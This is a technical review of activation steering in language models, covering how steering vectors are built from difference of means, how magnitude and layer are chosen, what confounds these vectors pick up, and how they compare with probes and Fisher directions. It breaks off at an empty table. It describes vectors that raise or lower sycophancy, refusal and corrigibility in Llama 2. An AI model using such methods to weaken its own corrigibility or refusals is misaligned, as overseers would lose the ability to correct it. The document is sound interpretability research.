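# Choosing the direction, magnitude and layer of activation steering vectors, and combining several

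## What activation steering is and what has to be chosen

Activation steering is a technique for changing a language model's behaviour by adding a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state partway through its computation. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same, so leaving the vector out restores the original behaviour.

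Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They told Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that people should eat only dessert at every meal, and asked for a response. When they added a "sycophancy" vector, multiplied by 2, at layer 13, the model called this a great idea. When they multiplied the vector by −2 instead, the model declined to recommend the diet, citing its sugar, calories and fat.

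Developers more often change a model's behaviour with prompt instructions or fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. Steering needs no further training. Panickssery and colleagues could compute a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7B chat model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Steering does need access to the model's internals, and the user has to choose several settings. In the dessert example these were the vector, the factor of 2 and layer 13, and changing any of them could have produced a weaker effect or worse text.

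### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector. This vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used for some of their experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism, made up of parallel units called heads, brings in information from other token positions, and a small network processes each position on its own. The layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. An activation is any vector of intermediate values that the model computes on a given input. After the last layer, the model converts the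 final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the process repeats with the chosen token appended.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 13 remains in the sum at every later layer. Those layers also compute their updates from the shifted stream. Because these computations are nonlinear, doubling the vector's magnitude may not double its effect on the text.

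The length (or norm) of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + …). The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. Two random vectors with thousands of entries almost always have a cosine near 0.

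### The basic operation

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at one token position, v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient. The magnitude of the intervention is the length of what is actually added, |α| × ‖v‖. Most often v is the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on examples that do not.

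Suppose the residual stream had only three entries, with h = (4, −2, 4) and v = (1, 2, 2). Then h has length 6, v has length 3, and their cosine is 8/18, or 0.44. With α = 2, the model continues its computation from (4, −2, 4) + (2, 4, 4) = (6, 2, 8). The added vector has magnitude 6, and the cosine between the new activation and v is 0.85. With α = −2, the new activation is (2, −6, 0), and the cosine falls to −0.53.

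The formula does not specify the token positions at which to add the vector. Turner and colleagues aligned theirs with a chosen position in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt, but they suspect that using fewer, better targeted positions would allow a larger magnitude before the text degrades.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) lists two operations besides addition. One adds v when the activation's component along v is positive and subtracts v when it is negative, which amplifies that component. The other removes the component. In both, the shift depends on the activation, whereas plain addition moves every activation by the same amount.

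### Four choices that depend on one another

A user of the formula has to choose a direction, a magnitude and a layer, and also a way of combining vectors if they want to steer more than one behaviour. The three-entry example shows why it is difficult to make these choices one at a time. All three rows below use the same coefficient, α = 2.

| Case | Activation | Added vector | Magnitude | Cosine with v, before and after |
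|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | (4, −2, 4) | (2, 4, 4) | 6 | 0.44, 0.85 |
| Steering vector twice as long | (4, −2, 4) | (4, 8, 8) | 12 | 0.44, 0.94 |
| Activation three times as long | (12, −6, 12) | (2, 4, 4) | 6 | 0.44, 0.66 |

The second row applies whenever two recipes for v produce vectors of different lengths. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares the common recipes. A mean difference keeps whatever length the data give it. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, has length 1. A vector from a trained classifier has a length equal to the standard deviation of the activations along it. A coefficient of 1 therefore adds a different amount in each case. Im and Li chose the best coefficient for every recipe from the same list, which ranged from 0.5 to 3, so under these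 definitions the unit-length vector could never add more than 3 units. Its weaker results in their comparison may be partly due to size rather than direction.

The third row shows the effect of moving to a later layer, which arises because the residual stream grows as it passes through the model. In GPT-2-XL it grows by an average of about 4.5 per cent a layer, or a factor of 2.4 over twenty layers. Panickssery and colleagues searched for the best layer using one constant multiplier, then tried a range of multipliers at that layer. They acknowledge that this could skew the choice of layer, since different layers may need different magnitudes. Dividing the magnitude by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer gives the relative strength, which allows a fairer comparison between layers.

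When steering vectors are combined, the distance the activation moves along one of them also depends on the others. Suppose a second steering vector w = (2, 2, 1), also of length 3, has a cosine of 0.89 with v. Adding 2w alone moves the activation 5.3 units along v, nearly as far as the 6 units from adding 2v. Adding both therefore moves it almost twice as far along v as intended. A second vector at right angles to v, such as (2, 1, −2), would add no movement along v.

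### Origins

Activation steering took shape in 2023, after earlier work on word-vector arithmetic and on searching for steering vectors by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues avoided the search with Activation Addition, which subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on another, for instance "Hate" from "Love", and adds the scaled difference to the residual stream. Independently, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, shifted the outputs of selected attention heads toward truthful answers. On Alpaca, an instruction-tuned 7B LLaMA model, this raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Zou and colleagues then studied both steering and reading concepts out of a model, and found their directions mainly with principal components. Panickssery and colleagues (cited in later work as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced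 Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. They tested it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, and their set-up became a common starting point for later comparisons.

### How researchers measure success

A steering experiment has to establish whether the intended behaviour changed and whether anything else broke. Four kinds of measurement recur.

The easiest way to measure a steering vector's effect is a forced choice. The researcher gives the model a question with two lettered answers, one of which matches the behaviour, and records the probability the model assigns to the matching letter. Panickssery and colleagues averaged this probability over 50 held-out questions per behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it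 lowered the average to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average for sycophancy, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Some researchers instead report accuracy, which is how often the matching letter is the more probable one. The two measures can differ considerably because a small shift in probability across 50% changes which letter is more probable. For a self-awareness behaviour in a 7B Llama chat model, Im and Li report an average probability of 65% and an accuracy of 80% under the same steering.

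A second measure scores free text, since few users ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. A judge, usually another language model, rates how strongly each response expresses the trait. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 score responses from 1 to 10, though some of their reported averages fall below 1. In Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the vector for myopic reward, a preference for smaller, sooner rewards, raised the average rating from 1.65 to 4.38. Adding the refusal vector left the refusal rating at 4.62. The researchers warn that such scores can shift with the wording of the judge's instructions, and they checked a sample by hand. Multiple-choice tests cannot replace this measure, because when the researchers fine-tuned the same model on multiple-choice sycophancy questions, the training did not carry over to open-ended answers.

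A model can also score high on the trait without being useful. Li and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question with "no comment" is perfectly truthful, so they multiply truthfulness by informativeness.

The third measure is coherence, or whether the output is still fluent and sensible. A judge model can rate it, or researchers can compute perplexity, which is low when a second language model assigns the text a high probability. On prompts likely to draw out toxic text, Turner and colleagues lowered the toxicity of OPT, a 6.7B model, from 0.134 to 0.112, while perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8. With LLaMA-3 8B, toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and perplexity rose from 6.3 to 6.7. Li and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures how far the steered model's next-token probabilities are from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change. It was 0.61 for Alpaca and 1.41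 for Vicuna, another model derived from LLaMA. KL divergence also counts the intended change, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the output is less coherent.

The last check is accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, most often MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each subject, reduced each question to two options and recorded the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they describe as no significant effect. That description somewhat understates the effect of subtracting the hallucination vector, which lowered the score to 0.57. Random guessing averages 0.50 on a two-option test, so the drop removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

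### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one fixed vector to every activation makes sense only if a behaviour corresponds to something like a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally states the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. Its formal version separates three claims: the differences between paired examples of a concept lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries) can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it, which is the claim steering depends on.

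*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form faces direct counterexamples. Researchers have found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, and that several models represent numbers along a spiral. On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, the step from Thursday to Friday points 154 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday, so additive steering cannot use a single vector to move every day to the next.

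The weak form survives these cases, but Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute it, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". They propose testing the claim for one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset at a time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. A small change in how a feature is defined can determine whether it appears linear. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

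Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a feature is linearly readable and whether the model uses it to produce its output. A probe can test only whether the feature is readable. This matters when choosing a direction, because a vector that separates two sets of examples almost perfectly may still have little effect when added to the residual stream. The available theory is of limited help because the formal results of Park and colleagues cover only the last layer, just before the model computes its next-token probabilities, whereas experiments mostly find steering strongest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list that mismatch among the field's open problems.

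## Building a direction from the difference of two means

To build a difference-of-means vector, a researcher collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records one activation per text at a chosen layer. Averaging the activations within each set gives two points, μ₊ and μ₋, and the steering vector is the step from the second to the first:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

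Suppose the residual stream had only two entries. Three positive examples have activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0), which average (3, 1). Three negative examples have activations (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The difference-of-means vector is (2, 0). The second entry varies within each set, but its average is 1 in both, so it cancels.

Panickssery and colleagues subtract within each contrastive pair, then average the differences. Pairing the examples in the order above gives (2, 0) three times, so the average is again (2, 0). The two calculations always agree when each positive example has one negative partner, since both sum the positives, subtract the negatives and divide by the number of pairs. The result is the same even if the examples are paired differently. Matching (3, 1) with (0, 2), (2, 2) with (2, 0) and (4, 0) with (1, 1) gives differences of (3, −1), (0,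 2) and (3, −1), which still average (2, 0). Writing examples in pairs is therefore useful because it keeps the two sets alike in everything except the behaviour.

### One pair or hundreds

In the second pairing, one displacement was (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the final vector, so using only that pair would have meant steering along the wrong axis.

Turner and colleagues accept this risk in Activation Addition. They pad the shorter of two prompts to match the longer one's token count, then subtract the activations position by position, which gives one vector per position. The negative prompt can be blank. In GPT-2-XL, a vector from "weddings" minus a blank prompt raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. This is a favourable case because a single word captures most of what the researchers want.

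Panickssery and colleagues object that the single-pair method works inconsistently across behaviours and prompts. They used many pairs, from 290 for corrigibility to 1,000 for hallucination and sycophancy. Averaging over many pairs shrinks differences that vary randomly from pair to pair, but not those that point the same way in most pairs. With a few hundred examples, the vector barely changes when researchers draw a new sample.

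### Answer letters or written responses

Contrastive Activation Addition builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. The researcher ends one copy of the question with the letter of the corrigible answer and a second copy with the other letter, so the two texts differ by a single token. The researcher then records the activation at that token in each text.

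To check whether an answer letter can represent a behaviour, Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B Chat continue writing after the letter. The model typically went on to justify the answer. After the letter of a sycophantic answer, it wrote reasons for agreeing with the user, even where it would usually disagree.

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits that are extracted from full written responses. *BILLY* (2025) adapts the procedure to professional roles such as an environmentalist. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts for each role, and the model to be steered answered 20 questions under those prompts and under a neutral one. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the role. The researchers then averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response, averaged the results over each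 set of responses, and took the difference between the two means.

Later papers vary this recipe. *Persona Matters* (2026) replaces the neutral prompt with prompts for the opposite trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) keeps only responses that score above 50 for both coherence and persona strength, so that failed attempts at the persona do not dilute the average. *PERSONA* (2026) generates the prompts, questions and scoring rubric from a description of the trait, and reports that vectors for LLaMA-3-8B work well whichever model writes the prompts. Because the recipe needs only a description, it suits traits that have no existing multiple-choice questions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used it for 17 clinician traits, including empathy and premature reassurance.

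Written responses show the behaviour itself, but they also differ in length, vocabulary and content, which the letter pairs hold fixed. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses an approach between these two, with 200 pairs of sentences for each of the Big Five personality traits, each pair matched in length, topic and syntax.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven prompt formats on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 training examples from each of 36 multiple-choice datasets. For formats that included the answer, they read the activation at the answer. For the others, they read it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer, and used instructions or five worked examples to make the positive and negative versions differ. Every format moved the model toward the intended answers on average, and none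 was clearly best.

The vectors often differed considerably between formats, with cosines ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 for pairs built from the same data. Braun and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer and continuing after it require different computations. Directions almost at right angles can evidently have similar effects on the same questions, so a vector that works may not be the model's only representation of the behaviour. All the training and test items were multiple-choice questions, so the comparison cannot show whether letters or written responses are better for steering free text.

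### Where to read the activation

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of which text the model reads and which token positions supply the activation. They call this choice activation source selection. They kept the rest of the procedure fixed and tested three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The 20 targets were 11 things to mention, such as dogs or coffee, seven styles or moods, refusal, and nonsensical answers. They built each vector from 16 source prompts for its target.

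The text could be a prompt that asks for the behaviour, the same prompt with an answer that shows it, or the answer alone. The activation taken from each text was either the last token's or the average over all tokens. A steered output counted as a success only if a judge model rated it as showing the target and still readable. The table gives the success rate averaged over the three models.

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
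|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Vectors built from the answers alone were the weakest, although the answers are full of the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the activation just before the behaviour begins, at what they call the execution boundary, reflects what the model is about to do, while later activations mostly reflect what the text already contains.

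To test the idea, they wrote prompts that end at that boundary. For the target "dog", the prompt gave an instruction and three worked examples, then stopped mid-answer at "I feel less stressed with my". The last token of these prompts gave the best vectors on all three models, with success rates of 0.625 on Gemma, 0.640 on Qwen and 0.389 on Llama.

Another experiment used 16 tasks with one short answer, such as giving the antonym of a word. Once the model has written "small" in reply to "big", the task is over. Activations from before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included it. With a style, however, a model halfway through a cheerful reply is still about to write more cheerful text. This could explain why averaging over the prompt and answer did fairly well in the main comparison.

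The advantage of the prompt's last token is less general than the table suggests. The averages cover up to five ways of building a vector, one of which involves no subtraction. With the plain difference of means on Gemma, averaging over the prompt and answer scored 0.786, slightly above the 0.767 for the prompt's last token. On Qwen, averaging over the prompt and answer was also slightly ahead in the overall results, and again when a second judge model rescored the outputs. The best source also depended on the behaviour. For refusal on Gemma, the last token of the answer alone scored 0.625, while the last token of the prompt and answer together scored 0.037.

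The evidence that answers alone work poorly is stronger. The scores in the table are the best from a search over layers and strengths, which inflates all of them, but the gap remained when Ye and colleagues chose those settings on separate questions. Using the prompt's last token then scored 0.20 to 0.29 higher than averaging over the answer, depending on the model. This result does not rule out the persona-vector recipe, which the table does not include. As *Persona Matters* describes it, the model reads the prompt and the response together, and the researcher averages over the response tokens only.

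### What to subtract

Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative example. Contrastive negatives express the opposite of the target concept, while random negatives are arbitrary texts without the concept. The choice affects what the vector represents. For example, "Love" and "Hate" are both strong emotions, so subtracting "Hate" from "Love" removes much of what they share, such as emotional intensity, and leaves mainly the contrast between them. Subtracting random text from "Love" would leave that intensity in the vector.

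Sometimes researchers have examples of a behaviour but no matching counterexamples. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, including the positive examples. If a share p of the dataset shows the behaviour, the overall average is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, and the resulting vector is

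μ₊ − [pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋] = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

This vector points in the same direction as the difference between the mean of the positive examples and the mean of the rest, but it is shorter. In the worked example, half the data are positive, so the vector is (1, 0) instead of (2, 0), and the user has to double the coefficient to get the same magnitude. Subtracting the mean of the whole dataset saves the work of finding counterexamples, but it doesn't cancel any component that subtracting the mean of the rest would leave in.

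Ye and colleagues measured how much a closely matched negative helps. An activation at the execution boundary also encodes the chat format, the question and the unfinished sentence. Their remedy, tail subtraction, uses a negative with the same question and unfinished sentence but without the instruction and examples that called for the target. The table shows success rates for vectors built by averaging.

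| Model | Nothing subtracted | Ordinary negatives | Matched tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

The ordinary negatives were already neutral or factual counterparts of the positive prompts, in the same format. Using the same final question added another 14 to 26 percentage points.

### What else the subtraction can pick up

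A difference of means contains every difference between the two sets, whether or not it has anything to do with the behaviour. Suppose an incidental feature shifts the activation by a vector t whenever it occurs. If it occurs in a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones, it contributes

(p − q)t

to the steering vector. The number of examples does not appear in this expression, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

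Panickssery and colleagues found that activations in their format always separate by answer letter, whatever the behaviour. If the answer that shows the behaviour is A in 60% of the questions, the other answer is A in 40%, so the vector includes a fifth of the difference between the letters' activations. Making each answer A in half the questions removes that difference from the vector.

Even with balanced letters, questions on which the model already strongly prefers one answer have more weight in the average. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B the displacement between two answer letters grows with the model's preference for one answer over the other. Vectors from questions with a strong preference also steered more strongly, although much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave all the vectors the same length.

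Researchers sometimes build the two sets from a model's correct and incorrect answers, hoping to find a direction for good reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how this can fail on a task where the model judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. If most of the errors fall on one label, "correct minus incorrect" is largely "entailment minus contradiction", and adding the vector just pushes the model toward one label. A vector from principal components failed in the same way, so the problem is in the data rather than the averaging.

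The topics of the training examples can have a large effect on the vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the training data for ten concepts, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They tested a variant of the recipe that subtracts the average over all concept classes instead of a negative set. On the skewed data, its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept expression, relevance and fluency. The vector from the skewed data pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine of 0.849.

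One way to check a vector is to recompute it with shuffled labels, which keeps the examples and the procedure but mixes positives with negatives. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared Contrastive Activation Addition with this control at 109 combinations of settings. The real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while the shuffled ones had almost no effect. The shift therefore doesn't come from just any vector built from the same texts. A confound could still explain it, because shuffling also breaks the link between the positive label and any topic or letter that tends to appear with it.

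### Balancing the examples and removing unwanted directions

The most direct remedy is to make p equal q. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, does this for topic, following a design that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Each emotion therefore has the same mix of topics, so topic should largely cancel when Hollowell subtracts the average over all emotions. He also averages activations only from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion is usually clear. For entailment and contradiction, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* proposes balancing correct and incorrect answers within each label, or swapping the labels in the prompt template.

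Balancing works only for features that the researcher has thought of. A second approach removes unwanted directions from the finished vector. If u is a direction of length 1, the cleaned vector is

v − (u · v)u

where u · v is the component of v along u. Suppose the second entry in the worked example stands for topic, and a skewed dataset gives v = (2, 2). Removing u = (0, 1) restores (2, 0). When Xenos and colleagues removed the known topic direction in this way, the score rose from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the result on balanced data.

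Researchers rarely know the unwanted direction in advance, so in several studies of emotion they estimate it from emotionally neutral text. They run the model on this text, find the principal components that together explain 50% of the variance in its activations, and remove them from each emotion vector. They assume that anything that varies a lot in neutral text, such as sentence structure, has little to do with emotion. Hollowell found that this removed 18% of the variance in the raw vectors in Gemma 2 27B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applied the same step to two smaller models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using only 40 neutral stories.

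There is little evidence that this cleaning improves a vector. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) tested how well cleaned directions recognise emotions in new stories, and the correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, where chance would give 12. This result doesn't show whether the uncleaned directions would have done worse, or how well the cleaned ones steer. Cleaning can also make a vector worse. If the neutral text varied along the diagonal (1, 1), removing that direction from a correct vector of (2, 0) would leave (1, −1), which is shorter and points 45 degrees away from the behaviour. Neutral text also cannot reveal a confound that occurs only in the contrastive examples.

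Xenos and colleagues propose using the other concepts in the dataset for this purpose. Their method finds directions along which the target's activations spread widely around the overall average while those of the other concepts stay close to it, then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions. On the topic-skewed data, it scored 0.543 without topic labels and reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.071. The method needs examples of several other concepts. It would also keep a confound found only in the target's examples, such as a format that appears nowhere else in the data, because that too distinguishes the target from the other concepts.

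## Why the mean difference, and how it compares with other directions

Besides the difference of means, researchers have used principal components, the weights of trained classifiers and the features of sparse autoencoders as steering directions. For the same two sets of activations, these may point far away from the mean difference. Two mathematical arguments favour the mean difference, but both rest on assumptions that a language model may not satisfy, so the choice also depends on experiments.

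### The vector that brings the two sets closest

Im and Li start from contrastive pairs, each with an activation h₊ that shows the behaviour and an activation h₋ that does not. They look for the single vector v that, added to every h₋, brings these activations closest to their partners on average. Their measure is the expected squared distance

L(v) = E‖h₊ − (h₋ + v)‖²

where E stands for the average over pairs. Writing d = h₊ − h₋ for the displacement and multiplying out the square gives

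L(v) = E‖d‖² − 2v · E[d] + ‖v‖²

The gradient of L, the vector of its slopes with respect to each entry of v, is 2v − 2E[d]. It is zero only when v = E[d]. L curves upward in every direction, so this point is its minimum. E[d], the average displacement, is the mean difference.

Regrouping the terms shows how much distance remains:

L(v) = E‖d − E[d]‖² + ‖v − E[d]‖²

The first term is the spread of the displacements around their average, which no choice of v can reduce. The second is the error added by choosing any vector other than the mean difference.

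One pairing in the previous section gave displacements of (3, −1), (0, 2) and (3, −1), with a mean of (2, 0). Without steering, the squared distances are 10, 4 and 10, which average 8. Adding (2, 0) changes them to 2, 8 and 2, which average 4. Adding (3, −1) instead matches two of the pairs exactly but raises the third squared distance to 18, so the average is 6.

In this example, the mean difference moves the second activation further from its partner, increasing their squared distance from 4 to 8. The theorem is about an average, so it guarantees nothing for a single input, as Im and Li acknowledge.

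A larger limitation is that L measures the distance between activations, not the model's behaviour. Later layers may respond strongly to a small shift in one direction and hardly at all to a large shift in another. The theorem also holds for any set of displacements, including those from a dataset with shuffled labels or a confounding topic. The theorem fixes the vector's length too, since L is smallest at the full mean difference, with a coefficient of 1. Im and Li still tune the coefficient in their main experiments because they want the best behaviour rather than the smallest distance.

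### The safest choice when the model's own direction is unknown

In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Belrose gives another argument for the mean difference. Suppose later layers detect a concept by computing a linear score, β · x + a, from the activation x, where a higher score indicates more of the concept. Adding a vector u changes the score by β · u. A researcher who knew β would steer along it, but β is usually unknown. The labels on the examples may also be imperfect, because people mislabel some of them or because the model's concept differs slightly from the intended one.

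Belrose therefore assumes only that the model's score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. This implies that β · δ > 0, where δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is the mean difference.

The proof is by contradiction. If β · δ ≤ 0, the average score of the positive examples is no higher than that of the negative ones. Replacing each example's score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss, because the usual loss functions are convex. Moving both class averages to the overall average cannot increase it either, since this never lowers the positives' score or raises the negatives'. Every example now has the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

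Adding δ therefore always moves the model's score in the intended direction, and no other direction has this guarantee. For example, if δ = (1, 0) and β = (1, −2), then β · δ = 1, but the steering direction u = (0.6, 0.8) gives β · u = −1, so steering along u would make the concept less present. Belrose shows that the assumption allows such cases, because any β with β · δ > 0 can be rescaled to satisfy it. A follow-up EleutherAI post extends the result from adding a concept to erasing one.

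The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size. With β = (0.01, 5), adding δ would raise the score by only 0.01. The argument also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly at the steered layer. The guarantee can hold even when δ contains a large topic component, so adding δ may change more than the concept.

Researchers have less need for a worst-case choice if they can measure how the output responds to each direction. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that generates particle collisions. They could calculate the mass of each pair of muons exactly from the generated collisions. Vectors from a mean difference and from a linear probe changed these masses, but not in a way that made physical sense. The researchers then calculated the gradient of the mass with respect to the activations, and chose a direction that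 strongly affected pairs near the mass of the Z boson and hardly affected the others. The fitted Z mass was about 91 GeV without steering, and coefficients from −3 to 3 moved it to values between 62 and 131 GeV. Random vectors of the same length, with coefficients up to 2, left it between 89 and 92 GeV.

This comparison was not quite fair, because Urquía-Calderón and colleagues had used the first two vectors to try to change the number of Z-like events, not their mass. A suitable gradient is also harder to define for language models, because they produce nothing as easy to measure as a mass.

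### Principal components, probes and the Fisher direction

The first principal component of the activations identifies the behaviour only if the behaviour is their largest source of variation. Texts often differ more in topic or sentence structure than in the behaviour.

Computing the first principal component from the displacements has its own problem, because principal component analysis first subtracts the average displacement, which is the mean difference. Subtracting (2, 0) from the three displacements above leaves (1, −1), (−2, 2) and (1, −1), so the first principal component lies along a diagonal, 45 degrees from the mean difference. Im and Li point out that if all the displacements were identical, the subtraction would leave nothing and the component would be undefined, even though one vector could steer every example perfectly.

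A logistic probe is a linear classifier that estimates the probability that an activation h shows the behaviour as σ(w · h), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If w starts at zero, the probe assigns every example a probability of one half, so all examples have equal influence on the first training step. Im and Li show that this step points exactly along the mean difference. Later steps can turn away from it, because examples that the probe already classifies confidently lose influence and the difficult ones increasingly determine the direction.

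The Fisher direction, from the statistician Ronald Fisher's work of 1936, is

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies within a class and how the entries vary together. This direction gives the widest gap between the class means relative to the spread within each class. When both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, a logistic probe with enough data approaches it too.

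Suppose the negative examples average (0, 0) and the positive ones (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. The Fisher direction is then proportional to (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees from the mean difference. The accuracies in the table assume normal distributions and classes of equal size.

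| | Mean difference | Fisher direction | First principal component of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (1, −0.9) | (0.75, 0.66) |
| Gap between class means, in standard deviations | 1.00 | 2.29 | 0.55 |
| Best accuracy as a classifier | 69% | 87% | 61% |

The second entry has the same average in both classes, so it doesn't help identify the behaviour by itself. But it shares much of the first entry's random variation. The Fisher direction classifies so much better because it subtracts 0.9 times the second entry from the first, which cancels most of that variation.

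Lowering the second entry is a mistake when steering. Adding the mean difference, (1, 0), moves the average negative example exactly onto the average positive one, whereas adding the Fisher direction, (1, −0.9), moves it to (1, −0.9). In the positive examples, the first entry exceeds the second by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45. At (1, −0.9) this gap is 1.9, two standard deviations above the average. Few real activations lie there, so the later layers have had little training on such inputs. With a coefficient of 2, both directions make the gap too large, by 2.2 standard deviations for the mean difference and 6.3 for the Fisher direction.

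### An early comparison on true and false statements

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why a logistic probe may not find the direction that represents truth. If a second feature varies independently of truth, along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, the probe tilts to avoid interference from that feature, while the mean difference recovers the truth direction.

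They tested the idea on the LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as which country a city is in. To locate the relevant activations, they ran the model on a prompt containing a false statement, replaced individual activations with those from a matching prompt containing a true one, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including its final punctuation, had a strong effect. They then derived directions from these activations using a mean difference, logistic regression, and contrast-consistent search, which needs pairs of opposite statements but no labels.

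The mean difference classified statements from new datasets about as accurately as the other directions. But it affected the output more when the directions were used to make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

Marks and Tegmark's explanation requires the second feature to be independent of truth, but in their data it sometimes wasn't. In the statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A mean difference computed from those statements alone could therefore include a direction for probable text. Adding "not" to the statements reversed the correlation, to −0.63, so they also trained on statements together with their negations to cancel such features.

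*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, another classifier, distinguished true from false statements most accurately. The mean difference was reasonably accurate, but classification accuracy alone would have favored one of the other two methods.

### A direct test on Llama 2

Im and Li compared steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, adding each one to the residual stream at layer 13. They tested seven behaviours with two-option questions and chose the best multiplier for each method on separate validation questions. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the steered model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

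| Behaviour | Mean difference | Principal component of displacements | Principal component of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
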